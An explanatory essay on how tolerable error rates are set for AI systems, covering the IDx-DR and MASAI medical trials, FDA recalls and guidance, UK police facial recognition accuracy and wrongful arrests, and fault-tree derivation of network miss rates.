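IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The table shows how steeply the share of its positive results that are correct falls as the damage becomes rarer. The first row gives the results of a trial, and the other rows apply the trial's sensitivity (87.4%) and specificity (89.5%) to groups with less disease.

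| Patients with the disease | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (the trial) | 73% | 96% |
| 10% | 48% | 98% |
| 5% | 31% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

A clinic where 5% of patients have the disease would therefore send about two healthy people to a specialist for every patient who needs one. The real figure could be worse, because clinics with less disease often see milder cases, which are harder to detect.

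Prevalence also affects how suspicious a scan must look before the hospital should act. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after a scan are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such a scan is among people with the disease than among people without it. The ratio needed to reach the 2% threshold is about 2 when one woman in 100 has cancer and about 10 when one in 500 does. If the second hospital copied the first one's setting, it would recall women whose chance of cancer was only 0.4%.

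### IDx-DR, a test that decides alone

In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. Staff at ten primary care clinics, who had never photographed eyes before, had four hours of training and then photographed the eyes of 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye damage. Expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three trained readers graded them. The trial compared the system's results with the readers' grades for the 819 people who had both.

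The company and the FDA had agreed on targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical modelling, which corrected the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients, the results were:

| | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
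| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

IDx-DR's specificity was clearly above its target. Its estimated sensitivity was also above the target of 85%, but the confidence interval extends below that figure. The formal test was easier than these targets suggest, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or lower and a specificity of 77.5% or lower. A buyer can be confident that IDx-DR found more than three-quarters of cases under these conditions, but not that it found 85%.

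Missing data make the 85% more doubtful. Forty people had no expert grading, and Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would fall to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. Even under this deliberately harsh assumption, the result stays above 75%.

The system's misses were mostly among the less serious cases. It caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and 37 of the 38 whose expert photographs showed a threat to their sight. An overall sensitivity of 87% would be much harder to accept if the misses had been spread evenly across mild and severe cases.

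Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's written reasons for accepting these errors. A false positive sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see once a year anyway. A false negative delays treatment, but the disease progresses slowly and later tests can still find it.

Later tests are a weaker safeguard against missed cases than the error rate suggests. If each test missed 12.6% of cases independently, only 1.6% of cases would be missed by two tests in a row. But when 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, with different operators and cameras, 23 got the same result every time, so a system that misses a patient today would probably miss the same patient again tomorrow. Annual testing therefore helps mainly because the disease becomes easier to see as it gets worse.

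The alternative to IDx-DR also missed many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. They also report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If half of patients attended and the examination found 73% of cases among them, it would find about 37% of all cases. A less accurate test that reached everyone could do more good, provided the patients it flagged went on to see a specialist.

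IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final. An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial to less skilled photography in the clinics, a stricter reference standard and a less selected group of patients. A limit on errors therefore has to include the test conditions, or a manufacturer can meet it with laboratory images.

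### MASAI, software that assists radiologists

The Swedish trial MASAI set its tolerable error rate by comparison with existing practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

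The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen, either between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the mammogram. This rate reflects actual harm more closely than sensitivity does, because it counts the women who left screening without a diagnosis and were later found to have cancer.

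The trial's non-inferiority margin of 20% was a tolerable error rate, chosen in advance, for a method that saves radiologists' time. To pass, the trial had to show that AI-supported screening was unlikely to raise the interval cancer rate by more than a fifth. At the standard group's rate, the margin allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
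| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. The data are compatible with both the 12% cut in interval cancers that news headlines reported and an increase of up to 18%. The trial is good evidence that screening with AI is not much worse by this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better.

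The rise in sensitivity came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Based on the figures in the table, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women. Chance may explain part of the gap. Later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers anyway, and some might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. Results from later screening rounds would help to separate these explanations.

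Both groups had about 15 needless recalls per 1,000 women. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, and a miss is 50 times as harmful as a needless recall, the total harm per 1,000 women is equivalent to about 103 needless recalls for standard screening and 92 with AI, a reduction of 10%. At the unfavourable end of the interval, the AI total would be 119, 15% worse than standard screening. A health service would have to decide whether the saving in radiologists' time justified that risk. Gommers, quoted in AJMC (2026), argues that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload.

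### Deciding alone and assisting a doctor

The manufacturer of IDx-DR had to show that the system's own answers were accurate, because no doctor would check the images. The FDA also required the manufacturer to test the system under the expected conditions of use, measure how results varied between operators and cameras, and show that its training programme worked. The label has to give the confidence intervals. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which is unusual.

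MASAI measured the radiologists and the software together. This is the right test for software that assists, because the joint decision is what matters to the patient. However, such a test provides only weak evidence of how the same software would perform without radiologists, or with radiologists who worked differently.

A doctor's check can make a high error rate tolerable, but only if the doctor catches errors that the software makes. Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20%. If their misses are independent and either can trigger a recall, they jointly miss 2%. If the radiologist accepts every scan that the software clears, they miss at least 10%. The tendency to trust a computer's answer without checking it properly is called automation bias. Grainy scans can also raise the joint miss rate, because they make the same cancers hard for both to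 see. In MASAI, scans that the software gave a low score were read by one person instead of two, so a cancer that it scored too low had one fewer reader to catch it.

Under US law, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can check its recommendations. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. A network that reads scans fails the first condition,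 so it remains a medical device however closely a doctor supervises it.

The January 2026 version is more lenient towards software that works from patient records. The FDA will now generally not enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions stays regulated, because the doctor may not have time to review its reasoning. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA also removed a discussion of automation bias from its explanation of the third condition, and a day later withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington notes that the new guidance does not address AI. Many neural networks would have difficulty meeting the fourth condition anyway, since they give no reasons that a doctor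 could check.

The FDA is considering requirements for generative AI devices that would rise with a device's clinical significance and autonomy, according to a discussion paper from August 2026 described in National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The examples in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) range from showing a health risk score to prescribing medication. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would bring devices to patients sooner, but the first patients would face an error rate that nobody had measured well. The discussion paper is not policy, and it has drawn more than 500 comments with competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

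### Recalls and missing clinical validation

Trials as thorough as these two are rare. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found reports of a clinical performance study for half of the devices they examined. For a quarter of the devices, the documents stated that no such study had been done. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Without a clinical study, a hospital that sets a limit on errors can't tell whether a device meets it.

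Two studies examined whether untested devices are recalled more often. One of them, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

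Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and found a similar pattern in the raw counts:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank after they adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped almost completely. For devices with missing information, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval was 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues still count this as a higher risk because their rule required only an 80% probability that the ratio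 was above one.

Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. They adjusted for this difference, but Lee and colleagues did not. Ren and colleagues also used a statistical method that deliberately pulls weak effects towards zero, so they may have understated a real link. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so neither can independently confirm the other.

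Recalls are a poor measure of a network's error rate. A manufacturer may recall a scanner because of an electrical fault unrelated to its network. A network that misses one tumour in five may stay on sale for years if nobody compares its answers with later diagnoses.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective studies, or grant clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. A time limit would let useful devices reach hospitals early while giving manufacturers a strong reason to measure the devices' errors. For this to work, the FDA would have to specify, for each use, the highest error rate at which it would renew the clearance.

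## Setting the tolerable error rate for police systems

A police force that uses face recognition has to decide how many innocent people its officers may stop, question or arrest because of a wrong match. Unlike a patient, who accepts the risk of a false alarm in exchange for a chance of early treatment, a wrongly matched passer-by gets nothing in return. Missed matches usually matter less, because officers probably would not have noticed the wanted person without the camera either.

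Parliament's science office, POST, distinguishes three ways in which British police use face recognition. In live use, cameras film everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers to a match. In retrospective use, an officer submits a still image of an unknown person, and the software searches a database of people whom the police have photographed before. A few forces also let officers photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot. A wrong live alert affects a passer-by, while a wrong database match affects someone whose photograph the police already hold and who may never have been near the crime.

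### The guideline of one in a thousand

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, advises in *Key performance metrics* (2022) that the false alert rate of a live system should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. The only basis it gives is "operational experience to date". It does not weigh the harm of a wrongful stop against the benefit of an arrest. It is mainly concerned that a force that tries too hard to recognise everyone on its watchlist may get more false alerts than its officers can handle. The senior officer responsible for the system decides what level is acceptable.

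Even with a false alert rate of one in a thousand, most alerts can be wrong, because people on a watchlist are rare in a crowd. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. At 0.1%, the system raises 100 false alerts. If it recognises 90% of the people on the watchlist, it also raises 18 correct alerts, which are only 15% of the 118 total. The table shows the results at lower rates.

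| False alert rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 18 | 95% |

A force can also start from the share of alerts that it wants to be right and work backwards. If a share w of passers-by is on the watchlist, the system recognises a share r of them, and the force wants a share c of its alerts to be right, the false alert rate must not exceed

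wr(1 − c)/c.

In the example, wr is 0.00018. If the force wants 90% of alerts to be right, the limit is 0.002%, which is fifty times as strict as the guideline. The force also needs to cap the number of false alerts, because a system that scans millions of people can cause many wrongful stops even when most of its alerts are right.

### Results from live cameras

The Metropolitan Police in London, the largest British user of live face recognition, has far fewer false alerts than the guideline allows. In its latest annual figures, for September 2024 to September 2025, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct and led to 962 arrests, according to POST. The false alert rate was 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000 passers-by. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) says over three million people were scanned. The guideline would have allowed about 3,000 false alerts among that many people, and the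 Met had ten. The force had not published a 2026 edition of the figures by early November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

The Met's share of correct alerts is high partly because many people on its watchlists walk past the cameras. It got about 69 correct alerts per 100,000 people, compared with 18 in the example above. At that rate, even if 0.1% of people had triggered false alerts, 41% of all alerts would have been correct.

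British Transport Police had a similarly low false alert rate but no correct alerts. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026, at a cost of over £320,000. The system raised one alert, which was false. At the Met's rate, scanning that many faces would have produced more than 300 correct alerts. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations, or perhaps the system failed to recognise them. The alert count is consistent with either explanation. The College of Policing recommends testing recognition by putting police staff on a test watchlist, having them walk past the cameras and counting how often the system recognises them.

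Fewer than half of the Met's correct alerts led to an arrest. Watchlists also include people the police only want to check on, such as registered sex offenders who must obey court conditions. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met got 214 alerts and made 121 arrests, according to Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026).

Eight of the ten people in the Met's false alerts were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only ten people. If 40% of the people scanned had been Black, about three times the Black share of London's population, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about 1% of the time. On the same assumption, a Black passer-by's risk of a false alert would still have been low, at about one in 150,000. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and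 they arrested none of the ten.

Most of these numbers come from the police. Greater Manchester Police, for instance, reports one misidentification in over a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, complaining that forces in England and Wales are "marking their own homework". The article also shows that forces set their own decision thresholds. The Met has used 0.64 since July 2024, although POST gives the figure as 0.6. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, but its officers can apply to lower it if they give a full rationale. Essex Police used 55, but with different software whose scores are not comparable.

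### Searching the Police National Database

Retrospective facial recognition searches attract less public attention than street cameras, but they raise more serious doubts about errors. UK law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 such searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The Police National Database holds about 19 million searchable photographs of people in custody. Its software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of the faces most similar to the one in the probe image. If officers set no minimum similarity score, the software returns a list even when the person in the probe image is not in the database, and everyone on that list is innocent of the crime.

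The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested facial recognition software for the government (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. A search for someone who is not in the database counts as a false positive if it returns anyone.

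| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all searches | Black subjects | Asian subjects | White subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software produced false positives for Black subjects more than 100 times as often as for white subjects, a gap too large to be due to chance. Almost all of the false positives for Black subjects involved women. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A limit on the overall rate, which was 2.7%, would hide both differences.

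Who becomes a suspect depends both on these differences and on whose images the police search for. The laboratory found that the mix of probe images could have a larger effect than the software's bias. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the wrongly returned top candidates when every group supplied the same number of probe images. When the mix followed police arrest numbers, which include few Black women, the share fell to 9%.

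The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. It also acknowledges that, "in a limited set of circumstances", the software at this setting was more likely to return wrong people from some groups. It does not give the setting, but in the laboratory's results only thresholds of 0.8 or lower reached 99%, so the police were probably accepting a false positive rate of at least 2.7%. If half of the 300,000 annual searches were for people not in the database, that rate would produce about 4,000 searches a year that returned only wrong people. Officers would reject many of these candidates on sight.

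Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council had already adopted a stricter threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was then in use.

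The forces' complaint is understandable, but the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads they lost, because some of the missing matches must have been wrong. On the laboratory's images, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false positive and lost only about 7% of the correct matches. A strict threshold probably loses more correct matches in practice, because real probe images are often much poorer and a blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score. Noise therefore gives police a reason to lower the threshold, which lets in more wrong matches. A sample of old searches in which police later identified the person could have shown how large each effect was.

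### What the laboratory did not test

The laboratory's photographs were much better than typical police evidence. The eyes were about 200 pixels apart, every face had to be in focus, and staff retook most kinds of picture if they were blurred. The Home Office lists CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media as the usual sources of probe images. The published rates therefore measure the software's accuracy on images with almost no noise, not how far it falls on a compressed image of a small face.

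The test database was also about a hundredth of the size of the real one. A larger database contains more people who resemble the person in the probe image, so the true false positive rate could easily be several times the measured 2.7%. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, going from 180,000 images to 19 million would raise the rate to 94%. That estimate is too high, since only 56% of real searches returned anybody before the threshold went up. Lookalikes are not spread evenly, so some faces produce many false matches and others none.

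After the results, the police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought new software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of the new software on the same photographs. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051, and the lowest score for a right person was 3,981. Any threshold between the two found every person with no false positives, so the results did not differ between groups.

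Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a lower threshold, 5% of searches for people not in the database returned a match, and the rate was 6.6% for Black subjects and 3.5% for white subjects. That gap was not statistically significant, though a difference between age groups was. At a very high threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. The new software looks much better than the old, but the government's claim that it is free of bias is true only at suitable thresholds and with clear pictures. Blur would lower the scores of correct matches and could push some below the threshold.

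The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the second test leaves later changes to the settings to the police as operational policy. This is a weak safeguard, given the reversal in 2024. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised that forces could start using the new software in 2027, about a year later than first planned.

### Wrongful arrests

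The best-documented wrongful arrests come from the United States. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched an old driving licence photograph of Williams to a dim, grainy frame from the shop's security video, which showed a man in a baseball cap who was not facing the camera. Police had then shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and the contractor picked out Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

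In February 2023, the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The probe image came from a petrol station's security video, and the software returned a police photograph of her taken eight years earlier. The victim picked her from a set of six photographs. She spent about 11 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

In both cases, the police treated a witness's choice as independent confirmation of the match. But face recognition software searches a huge collection for the face most like the one in the image, so an innocent person it finds will often be a good lookalike. A witness who sees that person's photograph among five or so others is quite likely to choose it. Noise made the Williams match less reliable, but a simple check of where he was on the day of the theft could still have prevented the arrest.

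Britain has had similar cases. Big Brother Watch cites Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden in London whose case reached court. According to the South West Londoner, officers in London also held Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, for 30 minutes after a false alert from a live camera, and threatened him with arrest although he had shown them several identity documents.

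Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, police chiefs' records listed no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. POST, however, reports that retrospective face recognition contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. A low count would be more reassuring if forces kept better records. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (November 2026), the police inspectorate HMICFRS found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that auditors also found blurred probe images and images with several faces.

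Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the inspectors' figures for the 43 forces in England and Wales. Two audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none. These records are too poor for anyone to set a tolerable rate of wrongful arrests or check that forces keep to it.

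### Number plates and weapons

Number-plate readers produce fewer false alerts than misreads, because a misread plate causes an alert only if the wrong number is on the police list. A false alert can still be dangerous. One night in 2009, a reader in San Francisco misread a 3 as a 7 and matched Denise Green's car to a stolen vehicle. Its photograph of the plate was too blurred to read. Officers stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her before anyone compared her actual plate with the alert. This error is easier to prevent than a wrong face match, because an officer behind the car can usually read the plate.

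The base-rate problem is extreme for gun-detection cameras. If a school has one gun incident in ten years and one false alert a month, 120 of its 121 alerts will be false. In October 2025, software at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Reviewers cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this, and the school called the police. Armed officers handcuffed the 16-year-old. The tolerable false alert rate for such a system has to be very low because responders expect to meet someone armed.

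### Rules on use

Lawmakers have mostly regulated when police may use face recognition and what they must do after a match, and have left others to set the tolerable error rate.

The EU's AI Act has banned the police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025. They may still use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The country must have a law permitting this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. For both live and retrospective systems, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement takes effect later than the ban, and EU or national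 law can exempt the police from it on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

Britain has no statute specifically on face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. In April 2026 a court found the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology lawful, according to Arab48, and Big Brother Watch backed an attempt to appeal.

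The government now plans a law, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police and an independent body to monitor them and enforce standards. Police would have to show that each use was proportionate and based on intelligence, and independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. If a force broke the rules, the new body could seek a court order to stop it using the technology. The Home Office's announcement gives no maximum error rate. The biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular system worked well enough, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer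 little legal accountability.

In the United States, the rules vary by state and city. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019. Since 2024, Maryland has limited its use to certain serious crimes and has not allowed an arrest based only on a match. Detroit adopted one of the most specific policies in 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may not arrest anyone based on a match alone, and may not show a witness the matched person's photograph unless other evidence links that person to the crime. This rule addresses the step that failed in both Detroit cases. It also makes a higher error rate tolerable, because a wrong match can no longer lead to an arrest without separate evidence.

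### The police case and the critics' case

The police argue that face recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the 962 arrests made using the technology involved suspected violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation. Over several years, live cameras had led to more than 1,400 arrests, with more than 1,000 people charged or cautioned. In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), the head of the Met, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail unless it can use technology to keep pace with criminals. Retrospective searches also help identify missing and dead people, and reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media.

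A fair comparison should include the errors that police make without the software. Witnesses pick out the wrong people, and most stop-and-searches in England and Wales find nothing illegal. Ten false alerts in a year, with no arrests, is a very good record by that standard. The public seems broadly to support police use of the software, since Home Office research cited by POST found 64% in favour and 11% against.

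The evidence that the technology reduces crime is weaker. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a pilot in Croydon, south London, and police made 173 arrests. The Home Office says crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. Without data from a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. The inspectors found that forces generally could not show that retrospective searches had improved their performance.

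Big Brother Watch, one of the critics, accepts that there may be a place for retrospective searches under limits like those for DNA and fingerprints. It objects to searches at settings known to be biased, and to searches of custody photographs that the police should have deleted. It objects more broadly to live cameras because it regards scanning people who are not suspected of anything as a harm in itself, so a lower error rate would not answer its objection. The Met scanned more than 3,000 people for every arrest it made, and would have scanned just as many if it had raised no false alerts.

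## Turning a limit on harm into a limit on the network's errors

Engineers test a network by counting its wrong outputs on images. To test it against a limit on deaths or wrongful stops, they first have to convert that limit into a limit on wrong outputs.

Suppose a car maker adopts the European Commission's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and allows a tenth of it, 10⁻⁸, for pedestrians whom the car fails to brake for. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours, and one in ten of the resulting collisions would be fatal, the tolerable chance of failing to brake is

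10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁶ per encounter.

These inputs are invented, and a real manufacturer would need to replace them with traffic and injury data. The next task is to divide the one in a million among the parts of the car.

### Sharing the limit with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. Engineers break each cause down until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. They draw an OR gate where any one of several causes is enough, and the probabilities of rare causes roughly add up. They draw an AND gate where several causes must occur together, and the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

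The car in the example fails to brake if its brakes fail, if its computer fails, or if the camera network and the radar both miss the pedestrian. The maker could divide the limit like this:

| Cause | Share of the limit |
|---|---|
| Brakes fail | 10⁻⁷ |
| Computer fails | 10⁻⁷ |
| Camera network and radar both miss | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The AND gate makes the last share much easier to meet. If the two sensors miss independently, that share allows the radar to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the camera network to miss eight in 10,000. But if heavy spray blinds both sensors in one encounter in 100,000, that alone is ten times the whole limit. The maker should therefore put spray in the tree as a separate cause, directly under the OR gate. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, suggest treating a camera and a LiDAR (a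 laser distance sensor) in a similar way. They argue that the remaining noise in the two sensors should be almost independent once the analyst has fixed the weather and the scene.

A fault tree can divide the limit only among causes that its builders have identified. Dong and colleagues therefore start with a hazard and operability study, a systematic search for ways a system could deviate from its intended behaviour, and build their fault trees from the results.

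### From missed signs to missed images

Developers often state a limit for the vehicle and an accuracy for the network without connecting them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) cite a published safety-case template with two sample claims, that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template omits the steps showing how the second figure affects the first.

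*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) sets out those steps for an aircraft system, explicitly enough that the derivation can be reused elsewhere. A camera films the ground ahead while the aircraft taxis, and a network checks the images for "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn the crew. Pai adapted the system and its safety assessment from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

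A failed warning counts as minor in the assessment because the pilot should see the sign anyway. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. In the original fault tree, the share for missed signs was 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. For a flight assumed to last four hours and pass two signs, halving this share gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

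Pai also corrects the tree. The earlier version treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning system, but a warning can fail to appear while every component is working. Pai argues that a trained network needs a failure probability because inputs arrive with certain frequencies, and so wrong outputs do too. This holds even though the network always gives the same output for the same input, and other aviation software is not given a failure probability.

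The number of images depends on how soon the aircraft has to stop. It taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the network must detect signs from 85 metres away, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 m/s². Reaction and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system analyses 12 images in that time and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

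If p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and misses are independent, the chance of missing it altogether is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. The formula gives these results:

| Miss rate per image | Chance of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% |
| 0.124 | 0.02% (the limit) |
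| 0.2 | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 38.7% |

The highest acceptable miss rate is therefore 0.124 per image. Pai specifies 0.1, which lowers the predicted failure rate to a quarter of the limit. Pai later uses the gap between the two miss rates to calculate the size of the test set.

The network's allowed miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the system requires to confirm a sign. Requiring seven instead of six would lower the allowed rate to about 8% of images, and requiring five would raise it to about 17%. Dmitriev and colleagues required five and used a different formula, which gave an allowed rate of 19%. By the binomial formula, a network with that miss rate would miss a sign in 0.04% of operations, twice the limit.

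A lenient rule also produces more false alerts. If the network detected a non-existent sign in 5% of images, independently in each, lowering the requirement from six detections to five would produce about 17 times as many false alerts. Pai leaves false alerts for later work and concedes that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

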